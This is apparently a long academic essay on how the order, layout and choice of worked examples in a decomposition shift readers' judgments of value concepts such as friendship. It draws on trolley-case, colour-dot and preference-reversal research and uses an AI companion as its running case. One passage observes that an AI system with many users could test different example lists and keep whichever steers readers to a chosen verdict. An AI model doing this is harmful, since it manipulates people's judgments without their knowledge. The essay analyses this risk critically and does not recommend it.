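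Reading the footbridge case first draws attention to the path from action to death. The switch case has a matching path, so people notice it there too and approval falls. Reading the switch case first draws attention to the path from action to rescue. In the footbridge case that path runs through the death, so the verdict on that case doesn't change. Wiegmann and Waldmann expect one case to change the verdict on another only if the second case has a path matching the highlighted one and the two cases usually get clearly different verdicts.

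They introduce the theory with an advertisement against film piracy, an example closer to value concepts than trolleys are. The advertisement tells viewers that they wouldn't steal a car, a television or a movie, and then that downloading pirated films is stealing. The clear cases draw attention to the taking of someone's property, which downloading has in common with them. A viewer who had first thought about lending a book to a friend might have noticed different features of downloading.

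A rival explanation is that the footbridge case upsets people and the feeling lingers. Wiegmann and Okan (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgment*, had people read disturbing stories, one about incest and one about a neglected child, before the switch case. Neither story affected approval of the switch case, whereas the footbridge case lowered it from 4.02 to 3.28 on a six-point scale. In another experiment, a footbridge case in which pushing the man saved nobody had no significant effect, but a story about a doctor who kills a healthy person for their organs to save three patients lowered approval. An unpleasant case seems to affect judgments of the next one only if it also involves sacrificing one person to save others.

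Wiegmann and Okan also found that just reading the earlier case lowered approval of the switch case about as much as judging it did. This counts somewhat against the consistency explanation, since these readers had not stated a verdict, though they may have formed one privately. It also suggests that an example at the top of a decomposition could influence readers who only skim it before reaching the disputed case.

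The effect can also extend across more than two cases. In *Order effects in moral judgment*, Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012) presented five trolley cases in a row. When people started with the footbridge case and worked towards the switch case, their early disapproval carried over from each case to the next, and they rated the switch case much less favourably than usual. People who saw the cases in the opposite order rated them much as they would have separately.

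The asymmetry has exceptions. In one experiment by Mihailov and colleagues, participants considered whether to break one teacup to save five, either by diverting a toy train or by throwing the cup at a toy truck. The causal structures match those of the trolley cases, but here the verdict on each case moved towards the verdict on whichever case came first. Mihailov and colleagues call this a puzzle, and causal model theory does not predict it. We therefore probably can't assume that order would change judgments about friendship only in the acceptable cases.

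Most of these studies asked whether an act was bad or whether someone should do it, not what a concept covers. Mihailov and colleagues came closer to that question by asking whether the person at the switch had broken the rule not to kill. People were more inclined to say yes if they had read the footbridge case first, but the effect was small and borderline significant (d = 0.29, p = 0.053). When the cases involved teacups and a household rule against breaking them, order made no detectable difference.

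### The order of the components

Order might also matter within a single case, because people have to call considerations to mind one after another. Johnson, Häubl and Keinan based query theory on this idea in *Aspects of Endowment* (2007). They wanted to explain why people who have just received a coffee mug typically ask at least twice as much to sell it as other people require to choose cash over the mug.

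According to query theory, people work out what something is worth by asking themselves a series of smaller questions, such as why they would want the mug and why they would want the money. Answering one question makes it harder to recall answers to the next, so the first question tends to bring up more reasons. Owners begin with reasons to keep the mug, and choosers begin with reasons to take the money. Each group ends up with a different set of reasons and therefore a different price.

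Johnson and colleagues tested this by reversing the order of the questions. When owners started with the reasons for taking the money, and choosers with the reasons for having the mug, the gap between their prices disappeared. Changing the order also produced a similar gap among people who did not own the mug. This is good evidence for the theory, because the order should not have mattered so much if owners simply felt the loss of the mug more strongly.

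A decomposition gives readers a set of questions in a fixed order. If the first component is what a person gets from a relationship, readers may think of the AI companion's patience, availability and good humour, and then find it harder to think of how the relationship lacks reciprocity. Query theory predicts that putting reciprocity first would make them less willing to call the companion a friend. It also predicts that readers asked to write down their thoughts would list fewer about whichever component came last. But a written decomposition keeps all the components in view, so readers have less to remember than the people pricing mugs, and the effect could well be weaker.

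There is little direct evidence on whether the order of components matters. The value-tree experiments changed how objectives were divided, and the trolley experiments changed the order of whole cases. Pöyhönen's example of the 10 points and the 100 points suggests that it matters whether people start weighting with the least or the most important attribute, but the order in which they assign numbers can change while the list stays the same. To test the order of components properly, researchers would change only the order in which they are listed, keep the components, weights and examples fixed, and ask people whether the disputed case falls under the concept.

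Even if such a test found an effect, readers might have a sensible reason for it. People often put the most important item first, so a reader could take the order as a hint about the weights. In some decompositions order is part of the rule, so moving a line changes the decomposition. For instance, a later component may only break ties between cases that do equally well on an earlier one.

### Telling learning from an order effect

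People ordinarily reason by moving from case to case, so we should expect the first case to sometimes affect how they judge the second. Someone who reads the footbridge case may notice for the first time that flipping the switch also kills a person who was in no danger. If that changes their mind about the switch, they seem to have learned something.

In *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, Horne and Livengood object to treating order effects as proof that moral intuitions are unreliable. They distinguish updating effects, which researchers measure while participants are still going through the material, from genuine ordering effects, which remain after participants have seen all of it. They add that perception shows order effects too, and nobody gives up on perception for that reason. Sometimes the order is itself evidence, as when a smile followed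 by a frown means something different from the reverse.

Their distinction suggests testing whether two groups who see the same cases in opposite orders reach the same view once they have seen them all. If they do, the order affected only how they reached it. If they still disagree, something other than the content of the cases has influenced at least one group. The usual ratings of the switch case don't provide this test, because people who see it first rate it before they know about the footbridge. The question about double effect does, since it came after all the cases, but that result failed to replicate in 2015. By this strict standard, the evidence for a genuine order effect is much weaker than the trolley ratings alone suggest.

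The results for experts give some further support. Philosophers who said they knew the trolley cases were as sensitive to order as the rest, though someone who has known both cases for years is unlikely to learn much from rereading them for a minute or two. Their sensitivity to order is hard to describe as learning unless they had forgotten the other case or had never thought about it properly.

We can also ask whether people stand by the reason for their change of mind once they know what it was. Cushman and Greene mention a participant who had judged pushing a man to be worse than pulling a line, but who found the difference "hard to justify now" after noticing the role of physical contact. Someone who rejects the AI companion because it gives up nothing for its user can offer that reason whichever case they read first, but few people would offer having read about the dead author before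 the companion as a reason.

The most useful experiment on decompositions would let people revise. One group would start with the companion case and the other with the letters case, and both would then see the two cases together and be free to change any answer or component. Horne and Livengood doubt that the effect of reading a pair of dilemmas lasts long, and they may be right. But someone may adopt a decomposition in a single sitting and use it for years, so even a brief effect could influence their later judgments.

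## Can worked examples move the boundary of a concept?

A drafter's choice of examples may affect whether a doubtful case seems to belong to a concept, because people judge a case partly by comparing it with others they have just seen. With the same components, weights and pass mark, a list of five relationships might contain four close friends and one doubtful case, or one close friend and four doubtful cases.

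### Dots, faces and research proposals

The best-known evidence begins with a colour experiment in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018). Twenty-one Harvard students each saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, and judged whether each dot was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue. For some students, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the others, that share fell from 50% in the first 200 trials to 6% from trial 351 onwards. By the end, the second group were calling some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the first group's judgments had hardly changed. When clear members of a category become rare, people widen it to include borderline ones, an effect Levari and colleagues call prevalence-induced concept change.

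This widening was hard to prevent. In another experiment, with 39 students, the researchers said in advance that blue dots would become less common. In a third, with 91 students, they asked some to give the same answer whenever they saw the same dot again, and gave others the same request plus the offer of a $10 bonus for being among the five most consistent. The category still widened in every group that saw fewer blue dots. Payment may have helped a little, since the paid group differed least from the group for which blue dots stayed equally common, but the request alone did not help. A sudden drop in blue dots had much the same effect as a gradual one. When blue dots became more common, students called fewer borderline dots blue.

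The same thing happened with faces. Forty-eight students judged 800 computer-generated faces as threatening or not. As threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% of the total, the students began to see a threat in faces they had earlier considered harmless.

The last experiment comes closest to testing a value concept. Levari and colleagues asked 84 students to act as members of a research ethics board and approve or reject 240 short proposals. The researchers had used online raters' scores to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. In one ambiguous proposal, experimenters would hand out a plant that causes itching and say it relieves itching. The share of unethical proposals stayed at a third for half of the students. For the other half, it fell from a third to about 4%, and these students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals.

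Levari and colleagues tried warnings, instructions and payment only with the dots, so it is unclear whether these would work better for ethical judgments. They might, because someone who rejects a proposal can write down the reason and check the next proposal against it, which is hard to do when judging the color of a dot.

Widening a category is sometimes reasonable. As Levari and colleagues point out, a shopper's idea of a ripe banana should depend on the other bananas available, but a police officer should not start counting jaywalking as assault because assaults have become rare. Friendship seems more like assault, since whether someone is your friend should not depend on which other relationships a drafter happened to list.

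### Range and rank

Range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed in 1965, offers an explanation. According to the theory, people judge a case by combining its position in the range, meaning how far it lies between the lowest and highest cases they have seen, with its relative rank, meaning the share of the other cases that fall below it:

judgment = k × position in the range + (1 − k) × relative rank

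Here k is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the range counts. *Being paid relatively well most of the time*, a paper on satisfaction with pay, reports considerable support for this compromise in studies of wages, hypothetical tips, the sweetness of drinks and personalities.

Suppose someone is judging how harmful an act is. The act has a severity of 5, and k is 0.5.

| Severity of the cases seen | Position in the range | Relative rank | Judgment |
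|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |

Both sets run from 1 to 9, so the act is halfway along the range in each: (5 − 1)/(9 − 1) = 0.5. In the first set, two of the four other cases are milder, which gives a rank of 0.5. In the second, four of the five others are milder, which gives 0.8. The act looks worse in the second set because a larger share of the other cases are milder. If the person counts anything above 0.6 as a harm, the act is a harm only in the second set.

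The dots work the same way. A dot from the middle of the range is bluer than about half the dots when the mix is even, but bluer than nearly all of them when most are purple.

The theory also predicts that a more extreme example could cancel the effect. If the worst act in the second set had a severity of 21 instead of 9, our act's position in the range would fall to (5 − 1)/(21 − 1) = 0.2, and its judgment would return to 0.50. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe a 2022 study in which Levari tested this by extending the range of the rare category, and the effect shrank or disappeared.

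Other theories can explain the colour results. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two experiments that reproduced the colour shift. Both range-frequency theory and a rival, criterion-setting theory, could predict the shift's size and timing. The same researchers found that an uneven mix of colours changed how similar the colours seemed to people who were not sorting them into categories. So the mix may affect both how people see the colours and where they place the boundary between categories.

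### When someone marks the answers

Participants in the earlier experiments weren't told whether their answers were right. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) had people do the colour task twice, once without feedback and once being told after each answer whether it was right. Both times, the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. Among the 51 people analysed, the category "blue" widened without feedback but narrowed with it, and people called fewer dots blue when they had feedback.

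Lyu and colleagues suggest that people monitor different things in the two versions. Without feedback, a person who keeps answering "not blue" may suspect that they have become too strict, and relax. With feedback, people see their mistakes. When few dots are blue, most mistakes are calling a non-blue dot blue, so they become more cautious about answering "blue".

This matters for decompositions because worked examples usually come with verdicts. If a drafter lists nine relationships that fall short of friendship and one that doesn't, the AI companion might look fairly good by comparison to a reader who isn't told which are which. A reader who sees the verdicts might instead learn that friendship is rare and the standard high, and so exclude the companion.

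The effects of feedback can also carry over to later judgments. In the colour task, people who had feedback first tended to keep their stricter standard after the feedback stopped. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found that people became more cautious after a series that had few targets and gave feedback on each answer. A reader who studies a drafter's verdicts and then judges the companion alone is in a similar position.

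Someone who controls the feedback may be able to push people in either direction. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a breast-screening experiment in which exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people too ready to report cancer, even though cancers were rare.

The colour experiments are only partly comparable to worked examples. People in those experiments got feedback on their own answers and had little reason to dispute it, whereas a reader who sees a drafter's verdict on a friendship can disagree with it.

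### Is the effect general?

Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked novices and medical professionals to pick out abnormal blood cells. When abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20% of the images, both groups became more cautious about calling a cell abnormal if they got feedback, though the professionals less so. Without feedback, neither group's standard shifted reliably. Lyu and colleagues consider the widening effect weaker and less consistent than the narrowing one. They think the widening effect is most robust when people get no feedback, don't know how common the targets are and have no clear standard for what counts.

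A clear standard may not always prevent the effect. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people search for a letter T among Ls. Without feedback, the 98 participants falsely reported a T more often when Ts were rare. Still, if a vague standard does make the effect stronger, judgments about friendship should be more vulnerable than judgments about blood cells, because a pathologist can ask for another test, while a reader has no similar way to check whether a relationship really is a friendship.

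Studies of body size give a better idea of how large the effect can be and how much it varies. Devine, Germain and colleagues (2022), in *Changes in the Prevalence of Thin Bodies Bias Young Women's Judgments*, had 419 young women judge whether computer-generated female bodies were overweight. For one group, thin bodies rose from 50% to 94% of the images. One body had a body mass index of 23.35, well within the normal range. In the group that saw more thin bodies over time, the share who called it overweight rose from 11% to 25%, compared with a change from 8% to 9% in the group that saw a stable mix. Devine and colleagues had also expected the women to become more likely to see their own bodies as overweight, but did not find this.

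A 2024 replication of this experiment by Clearer Thinking, with 201 women, did not find the effect on judgments of other bodies. The organisation does not treat this as strong evidence against the original, because both studies had the same design flaw. The researchers had set the line between thin and overweight bodies at an index of about 20, but the judgments most open to influence turned out to be those of bodies between about 23 and 32. The design counted these bodies as overweight, so women in the group shown a growing share of thin bodies rarely saw them. The replication also had half as many participants as the original, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

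Devine, Germain and colleagues (2024) tested 164 young men in *Changes in the Prevalence of Muscular, but Not Thin, Bodies*. As muscular bodies became more common, the men increasingly judged average bodies to be non-muscular, but the mix of bodies did not have a similar effect on their judgments of who was overweight.

Albrecht and Spektor use the body studies to question whether the effect is universal. They report that it appears in body-size judgments for women but not for men, and suggest that it may depend on social expectations. Their summary omits the men's judgments of muscularity, which did shift. The results fit a narrower version of their suggestion, that people are more sensitive to the mix when judging traits their culture has taught them to notice.

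Albrecht and Spektor also trained a small neural network on sequences in which one category became rare. The network favoured the common category, the opposite of what people do without feedback. They conclude that simple learning from sequences may not be enough to produce the human effect. But the network learned from correct labels, and people who learn the correct answers also shift towards the common category, so its behaviour is not very surprising.

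Ammalainen and Eppinger note in *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that some people, particularly older adults, do not show the effect. Devine and colleagues, however, mention a 2021 study that reproduced the ethics result.

### From one borderline case to the next

The examples so far have affected people without requiring them to agree to anything. A drafter can also ask the reader to accept one borderline case and then use it to argue for another.

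In *The Psychological Mechanism of the Slippery Slope Argument* (2011), Corner, Hahn and Oaksford reported three experiments on why people find some slippery-slope arguments convincing. They traced the arguments' force to people's willingness to reconsider where a category ends. Once a borderline case is in the category, a similar case looks more like a member. The more alike the two cases are, the stronger the argument seems.

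A simple model shows how accepting one example could lead a reader to accept another. Suppose a reader places relationships on a scale of friendship from 1 to 9, and accepts a new case if it is within 2 points of one they already accept. They accept a close friend at 9, but an AI companion at 5 is too far away. The drafter then asks about a pen friend they have never met, at 7. The reader accepts the pen friend, and the companion is now within 2 points of a case they accept.

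The result depends on what the reader compares the new case with. If they use the average of the cases they accept, adding the pen friend only lowers it from 9 to 8. The companion is still 3 points away, so they reject it. A reader can also object that the pen friend is not a step towards the companion. The drafter put the two side by side because neither is there in person, but pen friends may care about each other, and whether the companion cares is the point in dispute.

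People usually make slippery-slope arguments to oppose the first step. A reader who sees where the pen friend example leads may therefore reject it, or ask for a rule that separates it from the companion example. Both responses are harder when the drafter reveals the cases one at a time.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) reports a similar effect among nine practitioners who used a tool to write criteria for AI outputs and grade the outputs against them. The practitioners needed criteria to grade, but grading led them to revise the criteria, and some criteria depended on the particular outputs they had seen. The paper calls this criteria drift.

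Much of this drift may be learning. People can't list every fault in advance, and an unexpected output may show them something they care about. But the study was small and was not designed to test whether a different batch of outputs would have led the same people to different criteria. The experiments with dots and proposals give reason to suspect it might. If a batch contains very few bad outputs, a mediocre one could start to look bad, and a grader might write a new criterion to exclude it without having learned anything about what they want. A reader who revises a decomposition while going through the drafter's examples could do the same, though the revision may not last.

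### Choosing which friendships to show

Range-frequency theory suggests that a drafter who wants the AI companion to count as a friend could surround it with relationships that are even less like friendship. This could change the verdict without changing the weights, because readers also have to judge how the companion scores on each component.

The companion failed with a total of 0.42 when what a person gets (G = 0.9) had a weight of 0.4 and reciprocity (R = 0.1) had a weight of 0.6. Suppose readers judge reciprocity as the theory describes, with k = 0.5, but still score G at 0.9.

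One drafter shows the companion alongside a singer's fan (R = 0), a friendly colleague (0.5), an old friend (0.8) and a devoted best friend (1). The companion is a tenth of the way along the range and above one of the four others, so readers judge its reciprocity to be 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.175. The companion's total is about 0.47, and it still fails.

Another drafter keeps the fan and the best friend but replaces the other two examples with a fan whom the singer once waved to (0.02) and a viewer whose comment a streamer once read out (0.05). The companion now ranks above three of the four others, so its reciprocity rises to 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.425. Its total is about 0.62, and it passes. Neither drafter has said anything false, and both lists run from no reciprocity to complete reciprocity.

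This calculation is an extrapolation. The experiments support the general idea that the mix of cases people see changes how they judge borderline ones, including in ethical judgments. They do not show that four examples on a page would be enough, because participants in the experiments on prevalence judged between 240 and 1,000 cases in a row. Those participants also had no written decomposition. A definition of reciprocity might keep people's scores steady, or it might leave them just as free to decide what counts as a little or a lot.

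Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. People judge diverting the boxcar more harshly after reading about the footbridge, although it should look mild by comparison. If friendship works the same way, showing the unreciprocated fan first would draw attention to what the companion lacks and count against it. But a list full of fans would count in the companion's favour if friendship works like the dots. The results may differ because a single, closely matched case highlights a shared feature, while a long series sets a scale, but the experiments did not compare the two directly.

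Because of this uncertainty, even a careful drafter may struggle to choose neutral examples. A drafter who only wants a particular verdict doesn't need to know which way a given list will push readers, because they can show different lists to different readers and keep the one that gets the most agreement. This is easy for an AI system with many users.

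## Do people have a settled view for the framing to distort?

A drafter who shows different examples to different readers may get some of them to call an AI companion a friend and others to deny it. The examples can have distorted the readers' views only if the readers already had views about such companions, and researchers disagree about how often people do.

### Discovered, constructed or partly open

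The economist Charles Plott thinks that people do have underlying preferences, and he named this idea the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). Sugden (2024) explains the hypothesis in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*. Each person has coherent preferences but may not reveal them in an unfamiliar task, where various biases can affect their first answers. According to the hypothesis, people with enough practice and enough at stake make considered choices that reflect what they preferred all along.

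In *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, Plott accepts that direct tests can reject the theory of rational choice, but he keeps it, partly because no alternative accomplishes as much. It is part of successful models of bidding and speculation, for example, and economists have used it to design new institutions.

The psychologist Paul Slovic defends nearly the opposite view. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), he argues that people often create a preference while answering the question instead of retrieving one they already had. The main evidence is the preference reversal, in which someone chooses one option over another but puts a higher price on the one they rejected.

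Lichtenstein and Slovic produced such reversals on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. One typical pair of bets, with chips worth 25 cents each, was:

- A safe bet, with an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
- A long shot, with a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when they named their lowest selling price for each bet, they asked more for the long shot about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot.

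A person who sticks to this pattern can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose they value the long shot at 15 chips and the safe bet at 9, but prefer the safe bet. An experimenter can sell them the long shot for 15 chips, swap it for the safe bet, and then buy the safe bet back for 9.

Economists tried hard to get rid of these reversals. David Grether and Plott designed a study to discredit the finding and dealt with 13 possible objections, including that the earlier experimenters were psychologists, but the reversals remained. Slovic reports that other economists eventually eliminated them, but only in markets with repeated trials, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

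Slovic's explanation is that how someone asks a question affects what people base their answer on. A price is an amount of money, so people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds. When one test of this idea replaced money prizes with things like cinema passes and dinners, preference reversals fell from 41% to 24%. In a later book, also titled *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic add that people use whatever cues are available, even misleading ones.

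Another of Slovic's examples is closer to weighting components. People considered two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more for each life saved. When asked to choose, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other groups filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied the same preference. People seem to give the most important attribute more weight when they choose than when they work out a number. A reader might likewise say the AI companion is not a friend, because reciprocity matters most, but set weights that make it count as one.

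The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff proposed an intermediate position in 1991. People have some basic values and firm answers to a few familiar questions, but they can't work out in advance an answer to everything they might be asked, so they have to derive most specific answers from their basic values. To do this, they must settle what the question is, understand its terms, work out what their values imply and put the result into words or numbers. A drafter can influence each step.

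Slovic's view is closer to Fischhoff's than it may seem. Slovic is mainly concerned with important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar choices, and nothing in the experiments suggests that people have to construct a view on whether a lifelong friend is a friend.

### Does framing show that there was no prior view?

The argument from framing effects to constructed preferences has two premises:

1. A person's answer to a question varies with how someone presents it.
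2. A person with a settled view would give the same answer however someone presented it.

It follows that the person had no settled view.

Most framing experiments only partly support the first premise, because they show each wording to different people. A gap of about 10 percentage points between two groups, like the one DeKay found with full descriptions, could mean that only one person in ten was sensitive to the wording. The casino results are better evidence because the same people gave both answers.

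The second premise is easier to doubt. A person with a settled view can still give different answers to different questions if the questions measure that view badly. In Pöyhönen's example of the 10 points and the 100 points, the person's ranking of the attributes is settled, but the weights measure it poorly.

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) argue in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions* that when surveys ask what people would pay for a public good, or when juries set punitive damages, the dollar figures are better understood as expressions of attitudes than as economic preferences. If so, someone might feel strongly and consistently about a polluted lake but have no stable amount they would pay to clean it up.

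To tell whether we are measuring a settled view badly or people are constructing one as they answer, we can show them their conflicting answers and see whether they recognise one as their own. In emails to Sugden, Kahneman describes some informal observations of people who considered whether they would buy a theatre ticket after losing either a ticket or the same amount of cash. People who first considered the lost ticket often refused to buy another, then changed their minds after considering the lost cash. Those who first considered the lost cash kept to their decision to buy when they then considered the lost ticket. Kahneman takes this to mean that people see their answer about the cash as closer to what they really want.

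In the disease problem, by contrast, people faced with their conflicting answers about lives saved and lives lost were "dumbfounded", in Kahneman's word, and neither answer seemed to reveal what they truly preferred. These observations were informal, but they suggest that framing effects differ in this respect, and that people may have had a view about the theatre ticket that one question obscured, but no view about the disease programmes that could decide between their two answers.

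Ferreira and Gravel, in *Revealing preference discovery*, report mixed evidence on whether inconsistency disappears with practice, though choices did become more consistent with experience in several experiments. Sugden and other researchers found that violations of the standard theory often persisted even after repeated practice with real incentives.

Such failures need not refute the discovered preference hypothesis, because its defenders can always ask for more practice or larger incentives. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (2001), in *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory*, observe that the hypothesis appears to insulate the standard theory from contrary evidence. Consistency after practice is ambiguous evidence too, because a person with no prior preference would also learn to be consistent if inconsistency cost them money. The evidence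 for prior preferences would be stronger if people who started from different framings all ended up with the answers they would give under good conditions, instead of each settling on whatever their first framing suggested.

Inconsistency also doesn't show which answer is right. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, use the coffee mug experiments as an example. In one of them, people who had owned a mug for a few minutes typically valued it at $7.12, while choosers, who did not own one, typically valued it at $3.12. It is hard to see why such brief ownership should make this difference, but that does not show whether the owners' price is too high or the choosers' too low.

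Infante and colleagues allow that some mistakes are clear. When suppliers sell identical electricity at different prices, we can safely assume that customers would rather pay less. The assumption is safe because the options have an obvious ranking that does not depend on how a customer sees them. There is no such ranking for the mug or for the weights in a decomposition of friendship.

The argument therefore shows that any view people had was too weak, or too hard to access, to control their answers in the experiment. It doesn't prove that they had no view. That difference may matter little to someone who reads a decomposition once and decides, because a view that emerges only after many trials with feedback and penalties would offer them little protection from the framing.

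### What steering does to a view

The three positions differ more over what a drafter does to a reader. The reader described earlier gives what a person gets from a relationship a weight of 0.575 because the drafter has split it into three lines. At that weight, the AI companion qualifies as a friend.

If the reader had a true weight of 0.4, the layout distorted their view. The companion should have failed, and a better layout would help the reader see this. The ordinary language of bias makes most sense on this view.

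If the reader had no weight in mind, the drafter helped form the reader's view rather than distorting it, and would have done so with a different layout too. This can be more troubling than distortion, because the reader has no earlier view to go back to. It also makes neutrality harder, since the drafter can't choose a layout that just reveals what the reader already thinks.

If a reader's basic values left the weight partly open, the effect of the framing depends on the limits those values set. A reader who is sure that the sick friend is a friend can accept weights up to about 0.67, so a weight of 0.575 completes a view that was partly open. Counting all four lines equally gives a weight of 0.75, which conflicts with that belief because the sick friend's total is then 0.45, too low to count as a friend. The same weight counts the singer's fan as a friend, with a total of about 0.53.

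The companion passes at both weights, so the reader could not tell from that verdict which had happened. To find out, the reader would have to check the sick friend and the fan again.

This middle position seems the most plausible for value concepts. People have some view, because they are sure about many ordinary friendships, but those judgments are consistent with a wide range of weights. Completing the view may not be harmless, because a drafter who knows that any weight up to 0.67 is acceptable can still choose the one that suits them. Whether this wrongs the reader is a separate question.

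### Building a preference well or badly

A constructed preference can still be better or worse. In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic compare people who design surveys about environmental values to architects rather than archaeologists, because the designers help build a defensible statement of what people value rather than uncover an existing one.

In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) describe faults that can enter while people construct a preference, and propose a "building code" of guidelines for reducing them. They say the code should depend on whether the purpose is design or prediction. A company that wants to predict whether customers will call its chatbot a friend should probably ask them when they are about as distracted as they will be when using it. Somebody designing a definition of friendship needs conditions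 in which they can think well.

Slovic suggests that for the second purpose, the process should be transparent, logical and free of arbitrariness, and that the quality of a decision lies more in this process than in the outcome. Quite different justifications can be equally legitimate if people have thought them through. Slovic also discusses the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who argues that doctors help construct their patients' preferences when they explain a treatment. MacLean wants doctors to do this consciously and without dominating the patient, which takes more back-and-forth than consent usually involves.

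For a decomposition of friendship, these standards suggest that the reader should be able to see that the companion passes because of a weight just above 0.5. The weight should have a reason other than the number of lines, and it should fit the cases the reader is sure about. The reader should also be able to change a component after seeing what it does. Two people could meet all of these requirements and still disagree about the companion.

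There is less evidence that anyone can meet them reliably. Gregory and colleagues recommended the methods decision analysts use to weigh many attributes, but researchers found the splitting bias in those same methods. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* reports a more recent attempt to apply the building code, with two managers of oyster habitats. Their weights appeared free of the bias seen in the road safety problem, where the main attribute counts for more when people choose. That is encouraging, but a study of two people can't show that the procedure works in general.

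### Accepting a definition and using it later

A reader who endorses a decomposition on which the AI companion is a friend may start to think of it as a friend, or they may agree while reading and then go on thinking of it as they did before. Landes and Reuter (2025), in *Conceptual Revision in Action*, tested this difference by trying to persuade people that Pluto is not a planet and that birds are dinosaurs, as most of the relevant scientists now hold.

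Their method, which they call masked time-lagged, separates the teaching from the test. First, 730 people read either a text of about 200 words or a longer one with pictures. Between 1.5 and 73.3 hours later (median 5.1), 560 of them took what looked like an unrelated survey from a different account, with other questions mixed in to hide the test question. Landes and Reuter excluded 12 who guessed the survey's purpose. A control group of 361 took only the second survey.

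The disguise matters because people who know what a study is about may give the answer they think the researchers want. The delay makes it less likely that they are just repeating something they read a minute ago.

Each person in the second survey answered one of three kinds of question:

- Completion: finish the sentence "Pluto is ..." or "Dinosaurs are ...".
- Feature listing: give three characteristics that come to mind for Pluto or for dinosaurs.
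- Categorisation: say which of four items are planets, or which are dinosaurs. The items included Pluto or a seagull.

Reading the material made people much less likely than the control group to count Pluto as a planet or to exclude the seagull from the dinosaurs. On the two open-ended questions, they were also about 20 percentage points less likely to call Pluto a planet, but they described dinosaurs as extinct about as often as the control group did. Landes and Reuter conclude that readers revised their concept of planet but not their concept of dinosaur.

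The study had only about 90 readers and 60 controls for each kind of question about each concept, so it could have missed a modest change. The questions were also not quite parallel. "Pluto is ..." invites people to say what kind of thing Pluto is, while "Dinosaurs are ..." doesn't mention birds. Someone who accepts that seagulls are dinosaurs could still think of Tyrannosaurus first and write "extinct".

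Earlier exposure to the idea may explain part of the difference. In a follow-up with 180 people, 49% agreed that Pluto is technically not a planet, but only 16% agreed that eagles are technically dinosaurs. Participants also thought Pluto was fairly similar to a typical planet and an eagle was quite unlike a typical dinosaur. Landes and Reuter also mention that shrinking a concept may be easier than expanding it, but their results do not settle this.

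The material may have changed people's beliefs about Pluto and seagulls without changing their concepts. Landes and Reuter accept that the categorisation results could be read this way. People may also have acquired a second, technical sense of the word, much as a tomato is a fruit in botany but not in cooking. Landes and Reuter think the open-ended answers are better evidence that the concept changed, because open-ended questions show what comes to mind by default.

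Someone who reads a decomposition could also end up with two senses of "friend", one they use while reading it and one they use the rest of the time. This might lead them to mistaken conclusions. Fischer, in *Conceptual control*, reviews evidence that words automatically bring typical features to mind, so that "tomato" suggests something red. People can usually set these features aside when the context rules them out, but Fischer finds that they sometimes can't when they reason with a new sense of a familiar word.

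Suppose a reader accepts a definition of friendship that requires only enjoyment and attentive replies, and so counts the companion as a friend. If they then assume it would go to some trouble to help them, the decomposition has changed which cases they count as friendship, but they still expect from a friend what the old sense of the word implied.

Unlike values, planets and dinosaurs are classified by scientists for reasons the public can mostly take on trust, and reclassifying Pluto doesn't require anyone to change how they live. The study's longest delay was only about three days. So we can't tell from the study whether people would keep a new definition of friendship for longer or give it up sooner. But it shows that what people agree to when asked directly can be a poor guide to what they will think of unprompted.

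The difference matters less if nobody has to remember the definition. A school that writes a definition breaking harm into parts into its rules, or a company that programs a chatbot with one, can apply it line by line for years. Explicit acceptance is then enough to decide which cases count as harm, even if everyone involved goes back to their old concept elsewhere.

### When a prior view can resist

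A reader can resist a decomposition without having a precise view. Suppose there are two components, and the reader is sure that reciprocity matters more than what a person gets. Their weight on what a person gets is then below 0.5, and the companion fails. They don't need to know whether that weight is 0.2 or 0.4, as long as they keep the same comparison when the drafter splits one side into several lines.

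Howes and Gifford (2009), in *Stable or dynamic value importance*, sent 276 residents a questionnaire about a realistic environmental issue in which two values conflicted. The importance people gave to the values varied with the situation, but how much it varied depended on how strongly they already held them. People who clearly put one value above the other tended to be less influenced by the situation. For people who held both values strongly, the results were inconclusive.

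Readers who have a firm verdict on the case itself can also resist the framing, even if they have no view about weights. The drafter can influence readers much more if they find the companion puzzling, and those readers are probably the most likely to ask for a decomposition.

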